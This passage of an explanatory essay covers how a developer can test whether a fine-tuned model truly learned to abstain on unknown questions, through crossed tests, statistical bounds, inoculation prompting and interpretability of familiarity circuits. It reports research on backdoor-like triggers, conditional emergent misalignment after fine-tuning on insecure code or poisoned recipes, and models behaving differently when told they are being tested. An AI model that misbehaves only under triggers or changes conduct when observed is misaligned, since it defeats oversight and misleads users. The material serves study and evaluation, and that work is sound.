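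| Group | Person | Answer-always | Answer-if-known | Surface-cue | Fixed-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, familiar-looking | Albert Einstein | 5% | 5% | 5% | 25% |
| Known, obscure-looking | Wisława Szymborska | 5% | 5% | 95% | 25% |
| Unknown, familiar-looking | John Estes | 5% | 95% | 5% | 25% |
| Unknown, obscure-looking | Ovrin Taskelund (invented) | 5% | 95% | 95% | 25% |

If she asked only about famous people and invented ones with strange names, the answer-if-known and surface-cue rules would both predict 5% for the famous people and 95% for the invented ones. The two rules make different predictions for the questions about Szymborska and Estes.

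Invented people are useful because no training text contains their year of birth, so any year the model gives is made up. But a model could learn to admit ignorance whenever a name looks invented, so some of the invented people need ordinary names, and some of the questions the model can't answer should be about real people. Questions that nobody could answer, like many of those in AbstentionBench, should be a separate group, because a model can learn to recognize them regardless of what it knows.

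The known questions with unusual names need the most care. If the base model is right about Einstein every time and about Szymborska seven times in ten, a tuned model that answers only when its confidence is high will abstain more often on Szymborska, and so will seem to be following the surface cue of an unusual name. The developer can avoid this by choosing groups of questions on which the base model is equally accurate.

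A real model may match none of the columns. Suppose hers abstains on 10%, 40%, 55% and 95% of the four groups, from top to bottom. It then abstains more often both when it lacks the answer (by 45 points for familiar names and 55 for unusual ones) and when the name is unusual (by 30 points if it knows the answer and 40 if it doesn't). An obvious next step is to train it on more known questions with unusual names. With 50 questions per group, a measured rate near 50% is uncertain by about 14 points either way, so small differences could be due to chance.

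Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, ran a similar test for harmful behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were for harmless dishes without fish. They then asked the model matched pairs of questions. None of the sampled responses were misaligned when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. For a question about making a quick buck, the rate rose from 0% to 4.3% when the question mentioned the maritime industry. The model was as accurate as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, so someone who relied on the usual tests would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

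### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose the model abstains on all of *n* unknown questions. If its true fabrication rate is *p* and the questions are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

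| Questions without a failure | Failure rate not excluded, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 100 answers without a fabrication, the model's fabrication rate could still be 3%. At that rate, if users ask 10,000 questions a day that the model can't answer, it would fabricate 300 answers a day.

The usual margin of error, based on the normal curve, is useless here because it shrinks to zero when there are no failures, which would imply that a model with 100 clean answers never fails. For this reason, Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, uses Wilson intervals, which give sensible results near 0% and 100% and also work when there are a few failures. For 0 failures in 100, the Wilson interval extends up to 3.7%. This is slightly above the bound given earlier, partly because a two-sided 95% interval leaves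 only 2.5% at each end.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Twenty wordings of each of 15 questions make 300 prompts, but a model that answers one wording correctly will probably answer the others correctly too. If results for two wordings of the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the standard correction for clustered samples divides 300 by 1 + 19 × 0.5, or 10.5. The test is then equivalent to about 29 independent questions, and the bound is roughly 10% instead of 1%.

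### Rewording, retraining and the untuned model

Paraphrases are still worth testing for a different purpose, to see whether the model responds to the meaning of a question or, like Claude Haiku 4.5 with simple sums, to its wording. In *BMMS*, Rhodes and Singer (2026) describe a set of tests for companies that must follow a written policy, including one that measures whether the model still obeys a rule after a rephrasing that keeps the meaning. Our developer could reword each question in several ways and count the questions on which the response changes between answering and abstaining.

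It takes several training runs to find out what a dataset tends to teach. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 in the same way, changing only the random seed. With one system prompt, an unwanted persona appeared in none of the responses from some copies and in up to 90% of those from others. Our developer therefore has to test the particular copy she plans to release, since it may behave differently from the average.

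She also needs to compare her model with the untuned one. If the base model already declines most questions about people with unusual names, her 400 examples didn't teach it to. Comparison with a model tuned on control data can rule out more explanations. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes. It gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned materials for a class. Models trained on secure code gave almost none in either case, so the effect came from the insecure code and not from coding examples or the wording of the test. A suitable control for our developer is a model trained on the same 400 questions with the "I don't know" responses assigned at random. If it produces the same pattern of abstention, her model didn't learn that pattern from the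 pairing of those responses with unknown questions.

### When behaviour depends on the prompt

The crossed test assumes that the model answers a test question as it would answer the same question from a user. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations, and the resulting models often violated this assumption. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. But when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, a model with only 20% insecure code in its training data gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

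Further training on harmless conversations reduced this behaviour but didn't remove it. A model trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the coding prompt. At that rate, a test of 100 answers would include no misaligned ones about two times in three. A test would need about 730 answers to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

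A model's behaviour can also depend on signs that it is being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) put the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" before a scenario about starting a war, which changed the judgements of a broad range of released models. A question on which two rules disagree is therefore less useful if it looks like an exam question and users never write that way.

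Some developers create this kind of dependence on purpose. In inoculation prompting, which Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) describe in *Inoculation Prompting*, the developer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and leaves it out when the model is in use. For insecure code, the instruction was "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This probably works because the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising, so training changes the model's default behaviour less. Tan and colleagues also trained a model on responses written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every example came with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English.

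Prompts can still elicit the behaviour a model was inoculated against. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) inoculated a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against five sets of harmful advice. On average, 1.2% of its answers were misaligned with an empty system prompt and 48.1% with the training prompt. Part of that difference is obedience, since the training prompt is an instruction to be malicious. But Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 models inoculated in the same way also gave misaligned answers under "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the untuned model. Tan and colleagues got some misaligned answers even with "You write secure code".

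So a tester can't find the triggers just by listing prompts that resemble the training prompt. In Kwon and colleagues' experiments, similarity in wording and meaning moderately predicted which prompts revived the harmful behaviour, with rank correlations of 0.67 and 0.51 for two sizes of model. For a model inoculated against writing in capitals, the correlations were weakly negative, at −0.24 and −0.19. Similarity in the models' internal activity was a better predictor in every case.

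### Fixed prompts can mislead the experimenter

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, point out that a training prompt can seem to work for a simpler reason. A model may tie everything it learns to any text that appears in every training example, whatever that text is about. If the test leaves the text out, the behaviour seems to have gone.

The researchers checked this by repeating seven experiments with irrelevant prompts, such as the statement that Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise. In five of the seven, irrelevant prompts also weakened at least some of what the model had learned. The inoculation prompts often suppressed wanted behaviour along with unwanted behaviour. In one experiment, the examples were both French and playful, and the prompt asked for playfulness. A model trained with a single fixed wording of the prompt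 also lost most of its French. When the researchers used thousands of rewordings instead, most of the French came back and the playfulness rose only slightly. In most of the other experiments, however, rewording also brought back the unwanted behaviour.

Even replacing one bland system prompt with another between training and testing lowered the rate of emergent misalignment. This affects how we should read other studies of generalization, because a model that looks harmless in a new setting may have learned the harmful rule together with the training format.

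Riché and Warncke don't think this accounts for all of inoculation's effect, but they can't determine how much it accounts for. They trained only one model per condition, and in the experiment with Spanish and capitals the irrelevant prompts strengthened the learned behaviour instead. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a direct comparison in which prompts that asked for the bad behaviour reduced misalignment more than placebo prompts did. Strong inoculation there lowered the misalignment rate from around 7% to 0.2–0.3%. Inoculation has an effect beyond that of an irrelevant prompt, but studies that don't compare the two will tend to overstate it.

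Suppressing a bad response also doesn't ensure a good one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* used a test in which the user makes a false claim about a mathematics problem, and the model has to reject the claim and give the correct answer. Inoculation rarely led the model to do both. Similarly, a model inoculated against fabrication could fabricate less without learning which questions it can answer.

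Our developer can fix this by varying the format as well as the question. If all her training examples began with the same system prompt, she should run the four groups with that prompt, with no system prompt, and with a few that her users might write. If the model separates known from unknown questions only under the training prompt, it has learned the answer-if-known rule for that prompt and something else for the other cases.

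### Is there one rule to find?

So far we have mostly treated a model as following one rule, perhaps with exceptions. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built models for which that assumption is false. They describe such a model as a weighted mixture:

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\, \pi_i(y \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the response, each π*ᵢ* is a complete way of behaving (a policy), and *wᵢ* is the probability that the model acts on it. Training may change the weights *wᵢ* without changing the policies.

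In the researchers' simplest example, every question carries one of two labels, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", and the questions under the two labels are identical. The Alice policy answers under label A and refuses under label B, and the Bob policy does the opposite. Each begins its response with its name. The researchers fine-tuned a small Gemma model on 1,500 examples, half from each policy, until it responded as Alice or Bob about equally often. At that point the model got about 40% of the questions right under either label.

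They then applied reinforcement learning with label A only, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy rose to 63% under label A and fell to zero under label B. The model could still answer the questions, which were the same under both labels, but it now always responded as Alice. Training with label B had the opposite result.

A simplified version of this model, in which only the weights can change, bears directly on rules that fit the training data equally well. Let *rᵢ* be the average reward of policy *i* on the training questions and *r̄* the average for the whole mixture. The weights come from adjustable scores η*ᵢ*, with *wᵢ* proportional to e raised to the power η*ᵢ*, and training changes the scores at the rate

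$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

Policies that earn less than the best reward eventually lose all their weight. If two policies tie for the best reward, *rᵢ* − *r̄* is the same for both, so the one with the larger weight gains faster and its lead grows. In the Bayesian calculation, 100 known questions left the odds of answer-always to answer-if-known at 2 to 1. In this model, rewarding correct answers to the same questions would increase those odds, as long as some other policy earned less.

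Barzdukas and colleagues also built a model that resists repeated correction. Each of its policies answers questions labelled with years up to a cutoff of 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refuses later ones. Reinforcement learning on 2025 questions improved the model's answers for 2025, and a further round on 2026 questions did the same for 2026, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. A developer who tested only on the latest training year would have seen improvement after each round.

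These models show that a single average can hide a mixture, but they are artificial, with explicit labels and policies that the researchers wrote, so we can't use them to estimate how often ordinary fine-tuning produces one. Suppose our developer's model abstains on half of the unknown questions. She can ask each question 20 times, using the same token-sampling settings her users get. If nearly every question receives about 10 abstentions, each response is close to a coin toss. If half the questions receive 20 and the others none, the response depends on the question, and she can look for what distinguishes the two halves.

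Random sampling matters because a test that takes only the most probable response can miss a policy with a weight of 40%. Barzdukas and colleagues had measured accuracy using only the most probable response, which exaggerated small differences between the weights. With ordinary sampling, accuracy before reinforcement learning was about 30%, as expected from an even mixture.

### Asking the model what it learned

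Asking the model which rule it follows would be much easier, and there is some evidence that it could work. Betley, Bao and colleagues found in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025) that fine-tuned models could describe behaviours that their training examples showed but never described. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of these experiments in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). They trained one model to prefer risky gambles, one to write insecure code, and others to steer users into saying a particular word. When they asked the first model, for example, whether it preferred risk or safety, all its responses matched its training. The share was 82–85% for insecure code and 56–72% for the word game.

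Some of these questions offer only two answers, so a guess would often be right. Bozoukov and colleagues also found that adding one fixed steering vector to the model's activity reproduced nearly all of the effect. A general shift toward risk could make a model choose gambles and answer "risk" when asked what it prefers, even if the answer didn't draw on any separate record of its choices. A similar shift might also explain a finding by Vaugrante and colleagues, cited in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), that emergently misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful and change their ratings after retraining.

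If a behaviour appears everywhere, it may not matter where the model's report of it comes from. But reports are much worse for behaviours that appear only under certain conditions, which are also the behaviours a tester is most likely to miss. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) fine-tuned models to misbehave when a prompt contained a trigger, then asked them for the trigger. The models scored at most 0.008 out of 1. Further training that rewarded them for proposing working triggers raised the scores to between 0.54 and 1.

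Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, likewise found that Qwen models of all sizes described their learned behaviours less than 10% of the time. They trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, on hundreds of models with known behaviours. With it, the largest of these Qwen models described behaviours that were new to the adapter 77.3% of the time. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, applied this kind of adapter to eight other fine-tuned models, and 59% of its responses confidently named a behaviour that the model didn't have. Their own adapter, which they train separately for each model, reduced that to 29%. An auditor who doesn't already know the behaviour can't tell a correct report from a false one, so she would still have to test each report with suitable questions.

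Most models also seem to describe AI assistants in general when they describe themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models to predict how often they would do things like give up a correct answer when a user objects. Across nine tests, the average correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04. Showing a model the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but asking the same model about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. Larger, more capable models showed no improvement that was specific to predicting themselves. Models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general.

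*Looking Inward*, an earlier paper by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), reported more positive results. Models trained to predict properties of their own responses did so better than other models trained on the same data. These models predicted single responses, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates across many situations, which may be harder to learn. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models got better at predicting that behaviour. But the training also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before.

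In Agarwal's experiment, a model became better at following a rule but worse at reporting it. He trained a Llama model to leave five ingredients, including garlic and butter, out of its recipes. The share of ingredient lists that avoided all five rose from 4% to about 90%. When asked what it would avoid that a traditional chef would use, the original model named 0.48 of the five on average, and the tuned models named 0.16 or 0.07, depending on the training method. Reporting didn't improve when he added 20 examples in which the model stated the rule.

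When asked which ingredients it would use for a given dish, the tuned model correctly predicted its own recipe for 87.8% of the ingredients. A predictor that knew only how often the model avoided each ingredient was correct for 77.4%. Listing ingredients for a dish is already close to writing the recipe, so the model's answers may be more a small sample of its behaviour than a report about it.

Both models would probably answer yes to "Do you admit it when you don't know something?", so our developer would learn little from asking it. The model that follows the answer-always rule was trained on text saying that good assistants admit ignorance, and it answers every question confidently, including this one. The developer can tell the models apart by asking a question to which the two rules lead to different answers, such as "In what year was John Estes born?"

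### What a finite test leaves open

No finite test can show that a model follows the answer-if-known rule on every possible question. If 10,000 test questions include none in Welsh, the results fit "answer-if-known, except in Welsh" just as well. A search program such as SURF can find exceptions the tester hasn't thought of, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that none exist.

She may not need such a general conclusion. Suppose her model will answer geography questions from a travel company's customers. If she tests it on 3,000 real questions, drawn at random from those the base model can't answer, and it fabricates no answers, she can be 95% confident that it fabricates answers to fewer than about 0.1% of such questions. She doesn't need to know which rule the model learned, or even whether it learned only one. A rule that fails only on questions about medieval law won't affect customers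 who ask about geography.

This works only if the sample comes from the intended use, including the system prompt and the way customers write. It gives little protection against someone looking for a trigger, because that person doesn't choose prompts at random. It also stops applying when the use changes. If the company starts taking questions about people, the developer can learn almost nothing about how the model will answer them from the geography sample, but she can at least use the crossed test to predict whether unusual names will cause trouble.

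## Looking inside the model for the rule

A model may fabricate a birth year for John Estes for several reasons. Perhaps its internal activity doesn't distinguish someone it has never read about from Albert Einstein. Perhaps the activity differs, but the difference doesn't affect the response. Or perhaps the difference used to make the model say "I don't know", and fine-tuning removed that effect. The crossed test can't tell these cases apart, because the model gives the same false answer in all of them, but they call for different remedies. "I don't know" examples can teach the model only a surface cue if there is no internal difference, but if there is one that goes unused, a few well-chosen examples might teach the model to use it when responding.

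So our developer should ask separately whether her model carries a signal that it lacks the answer, whether this signal affects the response, and whether fine-tuning created or broke the link between the signal and the response. Researchers often measure one of these and draw conclusions about another.

### Activations, probes and interventions

When a model processes a question, every layer produces a list of typically several thousand numbers, called activations, for each token. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

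A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations. Researchers collect the activations for many questions, label each question by whether the model knows the answer, and choose the weights so that the sum is high for known questions and low for unknown ones. They often grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a random known question scores higher than a random unknown one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. A poor score doesn't show that the information is missing. As *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes, the model may hold it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

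A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a separate small network that learns to rewrite the activations *h* as a sum of a few fixed directions chosen from many thousands:

$$h \approx b + a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots$$

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a direction, and each *a* measures how active that direction is. Training penalizes the number of directions in use as well as errors in the sum, so most of the *a*'s are zero for any given token. Researchers call each direction a feature and interpret it by reading the texts on which it is active.

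Probes and autoencoders only describe activity. To find out whether some part of it matters, researchers change the activations while the model is running, for instance by adding a multiple of *d*, and check whether the response changes.

### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of familiarity in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They tested the base models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They dropped the names in between.

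For each feature and each kind of name, they took the share of unknown names on which the feature was active and subtracted the share of known names on which it was active. A feature active on 70% of unknown players and 10% of known ones would score 0.6 for players. They then picked the feature whose lowest score across the four kinds of name was highest, which ruled out features that worked only for basketball players. They found a known-name feature by reversing the subtraction. In the smaller model, the known-name feature is active on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-name feature is active on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

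These features also affected how the chat version of the model answered. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names and even one about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the known-name feature, the model made up facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The model refused much less often after they changed its weights so that no layer could write to the unknown-name direction.

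Part of the effect seems to come from a change in how the model retrieves facts. Some attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, normally collect facts from the position of the name. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made these heads attend less to the name, even for known names. The feature may therefore keep the model from retrieving an answer as well as make "I don't know" more likely.

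The autoencoders were trained only on the base model, which suggests that the features existed before anyone taught the model to decline questions. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed an existing mechanism. If they are right, our developer's model can already recognize what it has read about, and her examples only have to connect that recognition to the words "I don't know".

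Ferrando and colleagues also looked at questions that a chat model did answer. They found a feature whose activity just before the response predicted whether the answer would be wrong, with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature is active on phrases such as those saying that a fire's cause is still under investigation. The model apparently had some internal sign that its answer might be wrong, but answered anyway.

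### A default of not answering

Anthropic's researchers found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku and described it in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025. They mainly used attribution graphs, which map the features that contributed to a particular output token and the other features they acted through.

Researchers asked a model about Michael Batkin, a name it didn't recognize. Given only the start of a sentence about which sport he plays, the model continued with pickleball. When they asked the same question in the usual chat format, it apologized and said it could find no record of him. The graph for the apology showed a group of "can't answer" features, which received input from features active on nearly any chat prompt. Not answering therefore seems to be the default in a chat, and something has to suppress it before the model can answer.

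When the question was about Michael Jordan, a familiar name, features for known names and known answers were active and inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers artificially activated these familiarity features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

This mechanism can misfire when the model recognizes a name but lacks the information to answer. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Several familiarity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model replied that it couldn't name a paper.

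The sequence of events in the Karpathy case is fairly clear. His name activates the familiarity features, these suppress the default, and the model then has to produce a paper title. Because the model has learned that he works on deep learning, a famous deep learning paper is the most plausible guess. This kind of fabrication can happen without any fine-tuning on answers the model didn't know, as long as the model treats a familiar name as a sign that it has the answer. That is close to the rule about rare names that our developer might teach by accident.

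Anthropic's researchers warn that they found only part of the mechanism. They had to push the features well beyond their activity on the original prompts to get interesting effects, and activating the unknown-name features didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan.

### From "a probe can decode it" to "the model uses it"

A probe can succeed by using activations that have nothing to do with the concept. Suppose that *k* is +1 when the model knows the answer and −1 when it doesn't, and that *n* is random noise. One activation is *k* + *n* and another is just *n*. The best probe subtracts the second from the first and recovers *k* perfectly, so half of its weight is on an activation that carries no information about whether the model knows the answer. Changing that activation would change the probe's output without changing *k*.

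Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much this matters in three open models. They compared directions of the form

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

where Δμ is the difference between the average activations of two groups, such as true and false answers, Σ describes how activations vary together within each group, and *I* is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the direction corrects for shared noise, as the best probe did in the example. When λ is large, it is simply the difference between the averages.

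The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. But for truthfulness, adding the best probe's direction to the activations changed the answers only 21–64% as much as adding the difference between the average activations, when both had the same side effect on unrelated text. For sentiment, the two methods worked about equally well. So we can't tell from a probe's accuracy whether its direction will be good for controlling the model.

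*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an existing truth probe for a Gemma 2 model judging statements as true or false. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 that most affected the model's output. Removing features on both lists reversed up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with about 6% for features only on the probe's list and about 1% for random features. Most reversals went from "true" to "false" regardless of which was correct, so these features affect the answer, but removing them doesn't make the model more honest.

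A probe can also miss information that the model uses. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer activations that affected the count even though a probe could barely read the count from them. It also found final-layer activations from which a probe could read the count, although changing them had no effect. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) therefore recommends choosing a probe's settings by how well interventions along its direction work.

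### Familiarity within its natural range

Even a successful intervention can mislead, because a large enough change to a feature may affect parts of the network that the feature never affects in normal use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the two published Gemma features for this problem. Strengthening the unknown-name feature in the published way raised abstention on unknown names from 33% to 79%, confirming the original result. When they then set the feature at the name's last token to a value near the top of its natural range, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. At the much higher value that the published method reaches, it rose by 12 points.

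They also swapped values between matched questions about known and unknown names. Let *Y*(*q*, *z*) be the abstention rate on questions *q* when the feature has the value *z*, with *K* for known and *U* for unknown. Then

$$\text{installation} = \frac{Y(K, z_U) - Y(K, z_K)}{Y(U, z_U) - Y(K, z_K)}, \qquad \text{removal} = \frac{Y(U, z_U) - Y(U, z_K)}{Y(U, z_U) - Y(K, z_K)}.$$

Installation measures how much of the normal difference in abstention between known and unknown names appears when a question about a known name is given the value from an unknown one. Removal measures how much of that difference disappears when a question about an unknown name is given the value from a known one. Che and Li did the same with the difference between average activations for known and unknown names, in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

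| What they swapped | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known-name feature, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Difference between averages, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Difference between averages, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 |

Installing the unknown-name feature's value accounted for only about 3 of the roughly 28 percentage points in Gemma's normal difference. Neither of the two published features had any effect clearly different from zero. The method can detect strong effects, since a set of features for singular and plural subjects in a small model scored about 0.95 on both measures.

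In Llama, the value from an unknown name was nearly enough to make the model abstain on a known one, but removing that value hardly made it answer. Che and Li edited only one token at one layer. Other tokens or layers may carry the same information, so the model may still abstain when one copy is missing. A failed removal therefore doesn't prove that a model doesn't use a signal.

I think these results are consistent with the broad account but weaken its simplest version. The models have signals of familiarity, and some of them affect abstention. But a single published feature accounts for little of the normal behaviour, so our developer couldn't predict when her model will fabricate by monitoring that feature.

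Steering also works least well in the cases where she most needs it. Sadeghi and Becker asked three models factual questions, allowed them to answer "I don't know", and sampled five more answers to each question. They then added an "unknown" direction to the models' activations. The table shows the resulting increase in abstentions, in percentage points.

| Original answer | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
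|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and repeated in at most 2 of 5 samples | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Wrong, and repeated in at least 4 of 5 samples | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Correct | +7 | +3 | +1 |

The false answers that the direction stopped were mostly ones the model had been giving inconsistently. False answers that the model repeated nearly every time were about as hard to stop as correct ones. This may partly reflect how Sadeghi and Becker obtained the direction. Most of their "unknown" examples were questions on which the models abstained anyway, so the direction may not capture what is different about a consistent false answer.

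### The commit-abstain circuit

A model can also have a useful signal that is too weak to decide the response. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied this in ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before the model writes its first token, every possible token has a score, or logit, that determines its probability. They sorted the tokens into a set *A*, which begin phrases such as "I don't know", and a set *C* of all the others, and defined the margin for an input *x* as

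$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in C} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in A} z_t(x)$$

where *z*ₜ is the logit of token *t*. A positive margin means that the model leans toward answering. In one example the margin was 3.25, so the best token for starting an answer was e³·²⁵, or about 26, times as probable as the best token for abstaining. The sign of the margin matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

The questions came from three benchmarks, each with both answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones are open questions with no definite answer in the first benchmark, questions paired with passages that don't contain the answer in the second, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed in the third. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models carried some information about which was which. But the margin was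 still positive for an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

To find the parts of the network that produce the margin, Nguyen and colleagues put a dial between 0 and 1 on every attention head and every feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. They trained the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they added pressure to turn every dial up in one run and down in another. They classed a component as promoting commitment if its dial stayed up despite the downward pressure, and as promoting abstention if its dial stayed down despite the upward pressure. About 5% of the components in a typical model met one of these criteria.

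The components that promote committing to an answer tend to come earlier in the network. The margin in favour of answering grew over roughly the first 80% of the layers, whether the model finally abstained or answered wrongly. It then fell sharply when the model abstained, but when the model answered wrongly, the later correction was too weak or too late to reverse the earlier growth.

The word "commitment" describes only part of what the earlier components do. The dials identify components that contribute differently to answerable and unanswerable questions, so these components help the model tell the questions apart as well as pushing it to answer. When Nguyen and colleagues switched them off, 31.7% of the inputs on which a model had leaned toward abstaining changed to answering, and only 3.4% changed the other way. The margin also became much worse at separating the two kinds of question.

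Finally, Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the contributions of these components and used it to decide whether the model should answer. This decision was right 81.4% of the time, up from 69.2% when they used the sign of the margin. A similar classifier trained on randomly chosen other components reached only about 69%, so the selected components contain extra information. On two benchmarks outside the original classifier's training data, the gain averaged 6.9 points.

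Most of the improvement came from answering more often when an answer was available. Needless abstentions fell from 32% to 12.7% of the answerable questions. If the test had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, which fits the reported figures, the share of unanswerable questions that the system answered anyway fell only from about 30% to about 25%. The classifier adds a separate decision to the system, so the improvement doesn't show that the model itself learned a better rule.

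No one can answer these questions, or at least no one who has only the supplied text, but "Where is Benedict located?" has an answer that our developer's model doesn't know. A model could detect that a passage lacks some fact without detecting a gap in its own memory, and Nguyen and colleagues explicitly exclude wrong answers to answerable questions. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise separates abstention caused by the query from abstention caused by the limits of the model's knowledge. Our developer would have to repeat the experiment with known and unknown questions before relying on this circuit. She should also use the four groups from her crossed test, so that a probe can't succeed just by detecting strange names.

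### What fine-tuning changed

The evidence that fine-tuning created the link between familiarity and abstention is mostly indirect. Ferrando and colleagues found the familiarity features in a base model and used them to change a chat model's refusals. Haiku guessed a sport for Batkin when continuing a sentence but declined to answer in the chat format. Both findings suggest that fine-tuning linked a familiarity signal the model already had to abstention, but neither compares the strength of that link before and after fine-tuning.

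Our developer could make that comparison by swapping activations between matched questions in both versions of her model. If the signal is present in both but affects abstention only in the tuned one, her examples created the link between signal and abstention. The opposite test would suit the chat models that stopped admitting ignorance after learning unrelated facts. If a probe still separates known from unknown questions in such a model, but swaps no longer change its responses as they did before, fine-tuning broke the link and left the signal intact.

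Other methods compare the model before and after fine-tuning without a hypothesis about what changed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 random web texts through both versions and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated each average into words by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word. They also added it to the tuned model's activations and read what the model wrote. For a model tuned on risky financial advice, the translated words included "stocks" and "investments", although the web texts were unrelated to finance.

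An AI agent with access to these results identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 tuned models. An agent that could only question the models, with 50 prompts for each, did so for 39%. The first agent got most of the details right for only 30% of the models.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a kind of overfitting. Every training example concerned the same subject, so the model could lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. When the researchers replaced this part of the activity with the original model's, the loss on the fine-tuning data rose. The loss on ordinary text fell for two of the three models tested, as one would expect if the model had been representing the subject where it didn't belong. Adding one tenth as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data greatly reduced the traces, and when the amounts were equal, the agent could no longer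 reliably identify the subject.

They warn that narrow fine-tuning exaggerates such traces, while broad chat training leaves few or none. We should therefore be more cautious about other internal findings from narrowly tuned models, including the shared direction for misalignment, since they may look cleaner than anything in a commercial assistant. Our developer would also learn only a limited amount from these traces, because a trace that reads "short factual answers" would describe her 300 questions correctly but fit both the answer-always rule and the answer-if-known rule.

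Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, try to put the effect of a dataset into a sentence. Fine-tuning looks for weights that make the training responses probable. They keep the weights fixed and look for a system prompt *s* that does the same:

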